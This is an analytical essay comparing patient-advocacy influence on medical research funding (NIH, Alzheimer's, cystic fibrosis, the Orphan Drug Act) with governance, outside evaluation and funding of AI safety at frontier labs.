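At one frontier lab, Anthropic, an outside group called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly own company stock. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. In 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board.

The trustees' vote on directors formally gives them more power than any patient has had at a drug company. Directors can replace the chief executive, who can decide how much computing power goes to safety research. But the trustees don't vote on research itself, and directors have many other concerns. The trustees have also published little about how they judge the board's work, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever changed a research decision.

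The trustees' power has limits too. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that a company belonging to its seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (October 2026) reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

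### Whether the seats influence research or only reports

A consumer reviewer votes on a study before it gets any money. METR, Apollo and Transluce examine models that a company has already trained or is training, and publish their findings. None of the three helps decide which experiments the company runs next or how it divides its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable.

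Of the assessors, Goodfire has the most direct route to changing OpenAI's research. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use its findings to make safety improvements, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore looks less like an independent check than the other assessors do.

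Reports can influence research too, as TAG's critique of NIH did, if someone with power over the budget reads them and acts. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a board committee that could press for better tests. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold could have a similar effect at Anthropic. If crossing a threshold obliged a company to do more safety research, and an outside evaluator decided when it had been crossed, that evaluator would help set the company's research agenda. For now Anthropic decides this itself, and METR can only disagree in public.

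The labs have also filled these seats only with specialists. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine have told Congress how chatbots affected their sons, but no parent scores a lab's proposals for research on how teenagers use chatbots. A parent in that role would need training, as the breast cancer reviewers did, and would probably change few scores, but could ask why a company had tested so few long conversations.

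## How much advocacy moved public research money, and whether research followed

The advocates on the Army's breast cancer panels help decide how to spend money that Congress has already granted. Social scientists have tried to measure how well patient groups persuade Congress to grant money in the first place. Their estimates suggest that lobbying brings in far more than it costs but moves only a small part of the NIH budget. It is harder to tell whether scientists then change their research, because some may change only how they describe it.

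### What a dollar of lobbying brought in

About 400 large American nonprofits were working on disease advocacy in the early 1990s, and more than 1,000 by 2003. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) examined what they had achieved by following 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012), Best collected the nonprofits' tax records, lists of advocates who testified to Congress, and figures on deaths from each disease and on research spending by NIH and the Army's disease programmes.

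The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) reports that for every $1,000 advocates spent on lobbying, their disease received an average of $25,000 more in research money the next year, but it cautions that it is impossible to separate cause from effect.

The lobbying budgets were small, so even a return of 25 to one brought in little compared with what NIH spent. At that rate, a group that spent $100,000 would bring in another $2.5 million, while NIH was spending more than $900 million a year on breast cancer by 2008. The return is also an average from a period when the NIH budget was growing quickly, and a group that spent ten times as much would not necessarily have got ten times the result.

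### How lobbying reached the grants

Congress often makes requests through soft earmarks, which appear in the reports that accompany its spending bills and do not have the force of law. Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a history of NIH funding policy, says that disease groups began lobbying for soft earmarks after the AIDS and breast cancer movements had won research money in the 1980s and 1990s. NIH staff told Myers that phone calls and visits often reinforced the written requests (*The Elasticity of Science*, 2020).

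In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) examined lobbying and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. They defined "rare" broadly enough to include Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. NIH did not publish spending on most of these diseases, so they estimated it by searching for keywords and compared their estimates with NIH's own figures for 33 diseases.

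Diseases with more lobbying got more soft earmarks. Diseases with more of these earmarks also received more money from grants that NIH had set up to steer research towards a particular topic. Grants for projects that scientists had devised themselves, which made up more than two-thirds of NIH's grants, showed no such link.

NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports that lobbying and earmarks may have determined the allocation of 3 to 15 percent of new NIH spending on rare diseases. This is compatible with Best's much larger ratio, because a small share of a very large budget can still be many times what a patient group spends on lobbying.

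NIH officials also have room to interpret what Congress wants. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, a congressional report included a request for research on the virus. NIH invited proposals for a Zika vaccine, but as part of a broader call that covered many drug-resistant bacteria and emerging viruses. Myers found that such calls rarely target a single topic, because the staff who write them also want to fill gaps in the agency's research.

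### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Research funding and lobbying for a disease can rise together even if the lobbying has no effect on Congress. Suppose that scientists discover the gene behind a rare disease. The discovery gives them something to work on, so they send NIH more proposals and receive more funding. It also gives families new hope of a treatment, so they start a charity and hire a lobbyist.

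Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in NIH funding when a disease offered better scientific opportunities, and that groups lobbied more for diseases that did more harm. They suggest that lobbyists may be giving politicians useful information about where research could succeed. If so, some of the money that followed lobbying went where a well-informed official would have sent it anyway.

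To isolate the effect of lobbying, researchers would need something that made patients lobby more without changing the science. The economists Kyle, Ridley and Zhang found something similar for government funding when they studied how other countries respond to the United States spending more on an infectious disease. A new drug target might lead every government to spend more at once, so they used changes in which research universities had representatives on the congressional committees that control spending. Those changes affect American research budgets for reasons unrelated to any discovery.

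The closest equivalent for lobbying might be a celebrity's diagnosis, which can suddenly bring a patient group thousands of new members. But a famous patient may also influence Congress directly, so this would not isolate the effect of the group's lobbying.

### The tenth of the budget for AIDS

After a slow start, AIDS eventually received more federal research money than any other disease. From the early 1990s, NIH spent about a tenth of its budget on AIDS under an informal arrangement that lasted until 2015. When Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, AIDS funding rose from about $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. Because the arrangement tied AIDS funding to NIH's total budget, activists did not have to win each increase separately.

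Other patient groups also complained about their funding relative to AIDS. They calculated research dollars per death for each disease and showed that theirs received far less. Politicians took up the comparison and pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to deaths, although NIH officials preferred to use scientific criteria.

Disease advocacy changed how policymakers thought about research money, which Best considers one of its most important effects. They had seen the money as going to the scientists with the best case, for everybody's benefit. They came to see it as going to patients with particular diseases, which encouraged them to ask which patients were getting their fair share and which deserved the money most.

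"Dollars per death" is easy to calculate but easily misused. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, largely because of new drug combinations. If the research budget had stayed the same, spending per death would have more than doubled, and AIDS would have looked even more overfunded because research had made it less deadly. The measure also leaves out disability, which is most of the harm done by illnesses such as depression and arthritis.

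The dispute did lead to better data on spending. Congress asked the Institute of Medicine to review how NIH set its priorities, and in 1998 the institute called for better tracking of spending by disease. Ten years later NIH introduced the system that produces the yearly figures advocates now quote. Sampat writes that before then, NIH leaders could dismiss unwelcome comparisons, partly because the agency had assigned grants to diseases inconsistently.

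In December 2015 NIH said it would no longer reserve a tenth of its budget for AIDS. By 2019 the disease's share had fallen to 7.7%, and spending on it was 19% lower than in 2008 after adjusting for inflation. AIDS still received more than any other of the 46 diseases that Ballreich and colleagues studied.

### Does the money follow the burden of disease?

Researchers now usually prefer to measure a disease's burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) rather than deaths. DALYs add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by its severity. According to Ballreich and colleagues, differences in U.S. DALYs accounted for 29% of the variation in NIH funding between diseases in 2019, while differences in 2008 funding accounted for 88%.

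Changes in a disease's burden had almost no correlation (0.08) with changes in its research funding. This suggests that a movement that wins a funding increase has a good chance of keeping it for years, even if its disease becomes less harmful.

Funding can still change despite the 88% figure. Annual funding in 2008 ranged from about $9 million for eating disorders to nearly $3.8 billion for AIDS. With differences that large, most diseases will stay in roughly the same order for a decade, even if funding for one of them quadruples, as it did for Alzheimer's.

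Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, found a much weaker relationship between NIH funding and disease burden. They compared funding for 27 diseases with five measures of burden: new cases, existing cases, deaths, years of life lost and DALYs. They left AIDS out of their main analysis because it distorted the results. Even so, none of the five measures explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding in 2019. Over the whole period from 1994, DALYs explained the most, averaging about 13%.

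Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies scaled their figures. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's percentage of total funding and total burden, so a few diseases with very large budgets strongly influenced the result. Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which treat a rise from $10 million to $100 million as equal to one from $100 million to $1 billion. Without logarithms, the correlation in their 2019 data was only 0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation and is close to Carter and Gevorkian's average.

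Results also depend on which diseases and measures researchers choose. In 2013, Sampat and two co-authors found that NIH funding correlated strongly with deaths and hospital stays. An advocate could therefore cite respectable research to argue either that NIH funding follows the burden of disease or that it ignores that burden.

None of these studies can determine how much research money a disease should receive. Scientists may have nothing promising to try against a terrible disease, and research on one disease often helps people with another. Work on HIV protease inhibitors, for example, helped scientists develop similar drugs against hepatitis C. Sampat describes a study he co-wrote, which found that an additional $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.3 more private patents. By a rough calculation, half of this effect was in diseases outside the funding institute's main area.

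### How Alzheimer's funding quadrupled

NIH spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2,398 million in 2019, in 2019 dollars. These diseases caused about 1.8% of the national disease burden in both years, so the increase was not a response to a sudden rise in harm.

Since the late 1990s, the Alzheimer's Association and other groups had argued that caring for ageing baby boomers would become a financial crisis for the government. According to Science (2018), the association estimated that the disease was costing the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid $186 billion a year and would cost them $750 billion by 2050. Advocates also pointed out that AIDS received a fixed tenth of the NIH budget although it affected far fewer Americans.

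Members of Congress formed an Alzheimer's task force in 1999. In 2011 Congress passed a law requiring a national plan, and officials then set a goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. Many Alzheimer's researchers thought the goal was unrealistic. Ronald Petersen, who chaired the board that drafted the plan, said merely hoping to make progress "isn't going to inspire anybody".

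In 2015 Congress told NIH to estimate each year how much money it would need to meet the Alzheimer's research goal, and to send the estimate straight to the president and Congress, without the usual cuts by budget officials. Previously, only cancer and AIDS research had been handled this way. The large increases began in 2016, after President Obama and Congress agreed to lift limits on federal spending. Funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias rose 56% that year, to $986 million, and reached $1.9 billion two years later.

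This increase would be hard to explain without advocacy, since neither the burden of the disease nor a scientific breakthrough can account for it. Several large trials of Alzheimer's drugs failed while the budget was growing. But the timing suggests that fifteen years of preparation led to increased funding only when Congress had more money to spend.

### Who gained and who lost

That fits what *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019) found over a longer period. Disease groups rarely fought each other over a fixed sum, although critics had worried that they would, and their campaigns were most successful when the NIH budget was growing. When medical research competed with other federal spending, it tended to win against programmes that helped the poor. Some of the people who lost out may therefore never have thought of themselves as competing with a disease charity.

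In 2013, the science journalist Virginia Hughes wrote that advocacy was more concerning once budgets began to shrink, because it then "becomes a zero-sum game". She added that some scientists feared it would weaken basic research and the people who run the funding agencies.

The Alzheimer's increase supports both of them. Between 2008 and 2019, the whole NIH budget grew by about $1.7 billion after inflation, while spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias grew by nearly $1.9 billion. That left slightly less money for everything else NIH did than in 2008. This doesn't prove that Alzheimer's advocates took money from other research, because Congress might have given NIH a smaller increase without their advocacy.

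To allow comparison between diseases, the last column shows each disease's NIH funding in 2019 divided by the DALYs it caused in the United States that year, based on figures from Ballreich and colleagues.

| Disease | NIH funding, 2008 ($ million) | NIH funding, 2019 ($ million) | Change | Dollars per DALY, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 3,770 | 3,037 | −19% | 7,312 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 530 | 2,398 | +352% | 1,183 |
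| Breast cancer | 935 | 709 | −24% | 505 |
| Lung cancer | 218 | 419 | +93% | 100 |
| Stroke | 381 | 350 | −8% | 91 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 97 | 112 | +16% | 22 |

The figure for AIDS is inflated because AIDS research also helps millions of people abroad and treatment has reduced the harm the disease does in the United States. But chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that smoking often causes, did more than twice as much harm to Americans as dementia and received about a twentieth of the money.

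Best found that stigma put some diseases at a disadvantage for research funding. Advocates tended to present patients as innocent victims, which did not help people whose illness others blamed on smoking or drinking, such as those with lung cancer or liver disease. People with pancreatic cancer, who often die too soon to campaign, also lost out on funding. Lung cancer funding has since caught up a little, but it is still only a fifth of breast cancer funding for each year of healthy life lost to the disease.

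An increase in one country's funding can also lead others to spend less. Kyle and colleagues found that when the US government raised its funding for an infectious disease by 10%, other governments and foundations reduced theirs by 2 to 3%. The United States supplied about half of the money for these diseases, so for every extra $10 million it spent, the world's total rose by about $7-8 million.

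### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Congress can direct money to a disease, but it needs scientists to do the research. Myers measured how willing scientists were to change direction by looking at who applied when NIH invited proposals on a particular topic. He used software to compare the wording of each invitation with the scientist's earlier papers, and judged the two to be closer when they shared a larger number of uncommon terms.

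Scientists mostly applied for money to do what they were already doing. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being among the 1% of scientists whose past work best matched a call affected the likelihood of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Offering more money also made a difference, but a much smaller one.

Myers estimated that NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding to move a scientist's next project by one standard deviation, the typical variation in how closely proposed work matches past work. An early version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year.

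One standard deviation is a fairly small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close match for that work, while testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Even that switch would require a fourfold increase in the scientist's expected funding.

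Scientists have good reasons to stay in their field. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and years of specialised knowledge may be of little use in another field. Some scientists also care deeply about their subject and would turn down money to study something else.

The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which depends on both the size of a grant and the chance of winning it, so NIH could provide part of the increase by making the grants easier to get. Targeted research may also be worth its extra cost, because Myers found that the scientists who applied for it were more productive, perhaps by enough to offset the extra funding NIH had to offer them. According to Sampat, this advantage disappears when comparisons account for who the scientists are and what field they work in, so the calls for targeted research probably attracted researchers who were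 already productive rather than making them more so.

### New researchers or new labels

The increase in Alzheimer's funding was a large-scale test of these ideas. The National Institute on Aging, which received most of the money, could fund Alzheimer's proposals that reviewers had ranked in the top 28%, compared with the top 19% for its other grants. The institute also offered a year of extra money to scientists with NIH grants in other fields if they added some work on Alzheimer's.

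Darren Baker, a biologist at the Mayo Clinic, had studied cancer and ageing and faced poor odds of winning a grant from the National Cancer Institute. He specialised in senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body. When he gave mice with an Alzheimer's-like disease a drug that kills these cells, the mice lost less of their memory. With those results he won his first independent NIH grant, for research on Alzheimer's, and he soon had a laboratory of six people.

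As the institute had hoped, many newcomers won grants for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias. Of the 452 scientists who won new grants from 2015 to 2017, 27% were receiving their first independent NIH grant, and another 36% were established researchers who had never had NIH money for Alzheimer's.

But the second group is hard to interpret. It would include both an immunologist who starts studying dementia after twenty years on something else and one who continues the same experiments but mentions dementia in the title of the proposal. Matt Kaeberlein, who studied ageing at the University of Washington, told Science that nearly everyone he knew was "putting the words 'Alzheimer's disease' in their grants". Carter and Gevorkian also describe researchers who added the disease to grants that had little to do with it.

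Nobody has measured how common relabelling was. Myers's results suggest that scientists would have been tempted to do it, since it avoids the expense of really changing direction. It isn't always dishonest, though. Ageing is the greatest risk factor for Alzheimer's, and a scientist who studies ageing may have only recently noticed the connection.

Alzheimer's research did shift in one respect, away from amyloid and tau, two proteins that build up in patients' brains and had been the field's main focus for years. Less than half of NIH's Alzheimer's research had been about anything else. By 2018 other subjects made up about 70% of the basic research and more than 60% of the work on turning discoveries into treatments, an NIH official told Science. The institute had asked for alternatives, so scientists were responding to that request as well as to the larger budget. Carol Colton of Duke University,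 who studied inflammation in the disease, complained that outside reviewers were sometimes less open to new ideas than the institute's own staff.

NIH missed the 2025 goal. By then the FDA had approved two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, that modestly slow Alzheimer's but don't stop it. Companies developed both drugs, and both work by removing amyloid, so they are weak evidence about the newer research. That research may need many more years.

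Money for Alzheimer's research, which had no guaranteed share of the NIH budget, turned out to be less secure than the tenth set aside for AIDS had been. The number of new Alzheimer's grants fell from 369 in 2024 to 177 in 2025, according to The Week's *DEI clashes lead to funding cuts for Alzheimer's research*. This may be partly because NIH began paying for more of its grants several years in advance, which left less money for new ones.

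### Public money for AI safety

Governments spend far less on AI safety than NIH spends on any of the diseases in the table. Britain has one of the more generous programmes. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Some of that money is private, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Another British agency, ARIA, had earlier committed £59 million to a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave.

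In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the military research agency DARPA, without specifying a budget. The National Science Foundation had run a programme on safe machine learning in 2023 and 2024, worth about $20 million and partly funded by philanthropists.

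These sums are hard to add up because they cover different periods, and no government publishes a yearly total for AI safety like the ones NIH publishes for each major disease. But they are small compared with the labs' budgets. OpenAI's $19 billion of research spending in 2025 averaged $52 million a day, more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

These sums look larger when compared with the size of the AI safety field. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £27 million would pay for 180 people for one year, and the field has about 600 full-time technical researchers. A campaign that won an increase as large as the one for Alzheimer's would give the field more money than it could quickly spend well. NIH had trouble finding enough qualified reviewers for the Alzheimer's proposals, even though it started with a much bigger community of scientists.

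It may take less money to get researchers to change direction in AI than in biology. A computer scientist who moves from making models faster to making them safer can keep the same programming tools and much of the same knowledge. The Alignment Project has tried to use this by inviting mathematicians, economists and specialists in computational complexity to apply methods they already know. On Myers's evidence, that is the least expensive way to attract people. But when fields are this close, it is also easier to relabel existing work as safety research, since almost any paper on making a model more reliable could mention safety in its first paragraph.

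Grants can't compete with what frontier labs pay their researchers, and most academics have no access to the largest models. For researchers at those labs, what matters most is how much computing power the company allocates to their work.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's 2023 promise to the safety team that Jan Leike helped lead resembled the AIDS arrangement, but the company intended it to last only four years.

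*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team had never come close to receiving its fifth of the computing power. The sources also said the company had never explained how it would calculate that share.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing capacity it promised would have become a smaller share of its total each year. NIH set aside a tenth of each year's budget for AIDS, so the money grew with the agency's budget. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had already secured in mid-2023. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2% of 2025 capacity.

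Advocates for people with AIDS could also check each year whether NIH had spent the money, and complain to Congress if it had not. The public learned how OpenAI had treated its promise of computing power only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. Without published figures, a company can make a generous promise, get credit for it and then quietly use the computing power for something else.

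### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company that did devote a fifth of its computing power to safety would still have to decide what counts as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), researchers led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, examined part of this problem. They investigated whether models that did well on safety tests were safer or just more capable in general.

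Researchers gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on a range of safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 for a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for another of whether they recognise ordinary moral judgements. A developer could have improved its results on either test by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

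The tests are still useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But a funder who paid for higher scores might be funding work the labs would have done anyway, much as NIH may have paid some biologists to continue their existing work under a new title.

In other tests, more capable models were not consistently better at resisting users who tried to trick them into giving harmful answers. They were also more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, where a safe model should do badly. Making models more capable would not have solved either problem, so additional safety money had a better chance of changing the outcome there. The study covered models available by 2024, and researchers would need to repeat it regularly because test scores that are unrelated to capability in one generation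 of models may be related to it in the next.

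## Patient groups as investors, and laws that changed company incentives

Public money can get scientists to study a disease, but a company usually decides whether to turn what they learn into a drug. Companies run more trials where they expect more revenue, which puts people with rare diseases at a disadvantage. Patients and their families have changed companies' calculations in two ways. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid part of one company's costs, and the families behind the Orphan Drug Act got Congress to offer incentives to any company working on a rare disease.

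### What the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation built first

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus. About 40,000 Americans have it. A group of parents founded the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation in 1955, and in 1961 it started a network of specialist clinics. The network grew from two clinics to 115 by 1980, according to *Transforming Care Models in Cystic Fibrosis*.

The foundation also built a registry of patients' medical records and, in 1998, a network of clinics equipped to run trials. Preston Campbell of the foundation explains in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress* (2018) that these helped drug developers because the clinics brought together a scattered group of patients and the registry helped researchers design their studies. He adds that scientists shared laboratory tests that used airway cells from people with cystic fibrosis who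 had received lung transplants, so a company could try out a compound without developing its own test.

Scientists supported by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation found the gene behind the disease in 1989, but companies showed little interest. By 1998 the median predicted survival was 32 years, and nobody was close to a treatment for the underlying cause. Robert Beall, the foundation's chief executive, began phoning drug companies to offer them money. Only two called back, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

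### How a grant changes a company's sums

Suppose a drug project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing a drug that earns the company $800 million. On average, the project would bring in $80 million, $20 million less than it costs, so the company will probably turn it down.

If a charity pays $40 million of the cost, the company spends only $60 million and can expect to gain $20 million. The company can still expect to gain $12 million if the charity asks for a tenth of the earnings. The charity then gets back only $8 million on average, which is a poor investment by ordinary standards, but it has bought a one-in-ten chance of a drug that nobody would otherwise have tried to make.

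Clinics, registries and shared laboratory tests can have the same effect without anyone paying the company. If they raised the chance of success from 10% to 13%, the project would bring in $104 million on average and just cover its costs.

### The contract with Aurora and Vertex

One of the companies the foundation won over was Aurora Biosciences in San Diego, whose robots could test thousands of compounds a day. The foundation paid for a feasibility study in 1998 and made a much larger award in 2000. The foundation puts that award at $40 million, while *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award recognizing transformative treatments* gives $30 million. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001, and in 2004 the foundation promised Vertex another $21 million for the project.

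Vertex's *Form 8-K/A* (2004) includes the contract, with some figures blacked out. The foundation's money paid for Vertex scientists to work on the disease. The contract set a milestone payment for the start of a clinical trial and gave the foundation royalties on any resulting drug. Joint committees oversaw the research. If Vertex interrupted the work, the foundation had special rights, and Vertex had to supply the information the foundation would need to use them. The drug pimozide, discussed later in this section, shows why a patient group might want such a clause.

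The contract also gave the foundation some influence over which drugs Vertex developed. In cystic fibrosis, a protein that should move salt through the surface of cells is faulty or missing. Drugs called potentiators help the protein work once it reaches the surface, while correctors help more of it get there. In 2005, with the foundation's agreement, Vertex put most of the project's resources into a potentiator, later named ivacaftor.

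Ivacaftor alone could help only patients with suitable mutations, about 4% at first. The foundation therefore kept paying for work on correctors, which people with the most common mutation needed. BioWorld reported that the foundation committed a further $22 million to this work through 2008.

Vertex had its own reasons to continue. In a presentation, Vertex (2012) said the disease suited its strategy of looking for "transformational therapies" and offered a solid scientific basis for finding one. It might have continued without the foundation's money, though probably more slowly and perhaps with only one kind of drug.

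### What patients and the foundation gained

The FDA approved ivacaftor in January 2012. It improved patients' lung function by up to about 10%, according to *Ivacaftor Therapy in CF Patients*. In 2019 the agency approved Trikafta, which combines ivacaftor with two correctors and suits roughly 90% of patients. In a trial of 403 people, lung function as a percentage of the normal level for a healthy person was about 14 points higher on Trikafta than on placebo. Those on Trikafta also had 63% fewer serious flare-ups.

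By 2023 the median predicted survival had risen to 68 years. The new drugs account for only part of that rise, since better care at clinics had been improving survival for decades. The 68-year figure is a projection that assumes today's death rates will continue.

In November 2014 the foundation sold its rights to most of the royalties to an investment company, Royalty Pharma, for $3.3 billion. It had given Vertex and Aurora more than $100 million, according to Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014). The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the investment at $150 million. Even at the higher figure, the sale brought in 22 times the foundation's investment. The foundation sold its remaining share in 2020 for $575 million, with a possible $75 million more. Part of the money now pays for research on treatments for people whom the existing drugs don't help.

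### Prices and conflicts of interest

Ivacaftor cost about $300,000 per patient per year, and Trikafta's list price was similar. In 2020 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that assesses drug prices, concluded that Trikafta's price would have to fall by roughly three-quarters to match its benefits. Patients in England waited more than three years for an earlier combination while Vertex and the health service argued over the price. Vertex (2025) reported product revenue of $11.02 billion for 2024, nearly all of it from cystic fibrosis drugs.

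Until the foundation sold its royalties, which were a percentage of sales, it earned more when Vertex charged more. Its members needed a price low enough that insurers would cover the drug without dispute. The sale removed most of that conflict, but Royalty Pharma would not have paid $3.3 billion unless it expected high sales.

The foundation could have asked for a limit on prices in return for its money, but this would have made its offer less attractive. Suppose that a price limit halved the earnings from a successful drug in the imaginary project above, to $400 million. The charity would then have to contribute $80 million instead of $40 million to leave the company with the same expected gain. The foundation had little bargaining power in 2000 because so few companies were interested. By the time it negotiated later payments, Vertex had promising compounds, and the foundation might have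 been able to ask for more.

Few patient groups have followed its example. Matt McCoy, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues examined 130 groups in a network that promotes this approach, and only 12% reported investing in companies. McCoy told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that he had seen no success on that scale since. He also said it was hard to judge how well such investments do in general, because groups publicise their successes and nobody knows how many other projects stalled.

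Cystic fibrosis was also an unusually good candidate because scientists knew the gene, patients already attended specialist clinics, and the foundation had money to risk. Sickle cell disease, another inherited illness, affects about 100,000 Americans, most of them Black. *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research* found that companies have funded more than twice as many trials for cystic fibrosis as for sickle cell disease. Cabral and colleagues found a similar pattern across diseases. Companies ran about 20% fewer trials for diseases that killed Black Americans at twice the white rate than for diseases with equal death rates, after allowing for deaths, expected revenue and scientific opportunity.

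A charity that invests in research on its own disease can widen such gaps. McCoy thinks the charity is entitled to put its own patients first, and that governments are responsible for making the overall distribution fairer.

### Patient groups that take company money

Money more often flows from companies to patient groups. In 2017 McCoy and colleagues studied 104 of the largest American groups and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. In Britain, 74 drug companies paid 341 patient organisations in 2020 (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023, *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*).

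Patient groups don't always disclose the money they get from drug companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes researchers who compared Eli Lilly's list of grants with the recipients' websites. Only a quarter of the groups disclosed the money, and none said how much they had received. However, a 2026 review, *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, reports that most patient groups do not depend financially on companies.

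*Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites four studies that compared patient groups' funding with their positions on controversial issues. Groups with industry money generally supported their sponsors' interests. For example, the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which received much of its funding from drug companies, opposed putting prominent suicide warnings on antidepressants.

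These studies can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because companies prefer to fund groups that already agree with them. Members of a mental health charity, for example, may honestly fear that a warning will frighten people away from a drug they need. Even if no group changes its position, company money can distort public debate, because the groups that agree with the companies can afford more staff and advertising.

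The effect probably matters most for prices. Patients and companies both want a promising drug approved, but their interests differ when the company sets the price.

### The families behind the Orphan Drug Act

Around 1980 Abbey Meyers, a Connecticut mother, learned that her son could no longer get pimozide, an experimental drug that was helping his Tourette syndrome. The manufacturer, McNeil Laboratories, had dropped it because it failed against schizophrenia, a much more common illness. Grant recounts in *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* that a doctor told her pimozide was now an "orphan drug".

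Sharon Dobkin, a New Yorker with a rare neurological condition, took a substance that her doctor had to prepare in his own laboratory because no company would make it. They persuaded their congresswoman to introduce a bill in 1980 that focused on existing drugs. But when Meyers contacted other patient groups, she found that many had no drug for their condition and wanted companies to look for new ones. *Orphans in the Market* (Mikami, 2017) explains how this changed the campaign. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House health subcommittee, wrote a new bill that offered companies financial rewards.

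The television drama *Quincy, M.E.* brought the campaign publicity. Maurice Klugman, a television producer who had a rare cancer, read a short newspaper article about the first bill. He and his brother Jack, the show's star, made an episode about a family affected by Tourette syndrome. Jack Klugman then testified before Congress.

Drug companies initially opposed special treatment for rare diseases. They wanted looser rules for all drugs, and McNeil's president and others told Congress that orphan drugs were a symptom of overregulation. The main trade association gave in when its rivals, the makers of generic drugs, offered to take on orphan drugs, which would have earned them the credit. President Reagan signed the Orphan Drug Act in January 1983.

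At first a company had to show that its drug would lose money, which the FDA found almost impossible to check. Marion Finkel, who ran the agency's orphan drug office, suggested defining a rare disease as one with fewer than 100,000 American patients. During a break in the meeting to discuss this, Meyers took Finkel, the only other woman there, to the ladies' room and asked for 200,000, because the lower figure would leave out Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Congress adopted the 200,000 limit in 1984.

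### What the law offers

For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA cannot approve another company's version for the same use. This is most valuable for a drug with little or no patent protection left. The law also gives companies a tax credit for clinical trials, which Congress cut from half the cost to a quarter in 2017. They can apply for research grants, and they don't have to pay the FDA's application fee, now more than $4 million.

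The tax credit works much like the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's grant, except that the government pays and does not choose the project. The imaginary project costs $100 million and loses $20 million on average. If $60 million of the cost goes on trials, a credit for half of that would save the company $30 million and turn the average loss into a gain of $10 million. At the present rate, the credit would be worth $15 million, and the project would still lose $5 million on average.

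### Did companies run more trials?

Companies brought ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. By 2002 the FDA had approved 232, according to Swann's *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act*. But the drug industry was growing anyway, so some of these drugs would have reached the market without the law.

Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, used a comparison group to estimate the law's effect. He counted new trials for 1,023 long-recognised rare diseases and for 148 uncommon diseases with too many patients to qualify under the law. From 1981 to 1983, companies started an average of about 11 trials a year for the rare diseases and 19 for the others. From 1984 to 1994, the averages were 72 and 70. Trials for the rare diseases grew more than sixfold, while those for the comparison diseases grew less than fourfold. Using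 a statistical model, Yin attributes a 68% increase in rare-disease trials to the law.

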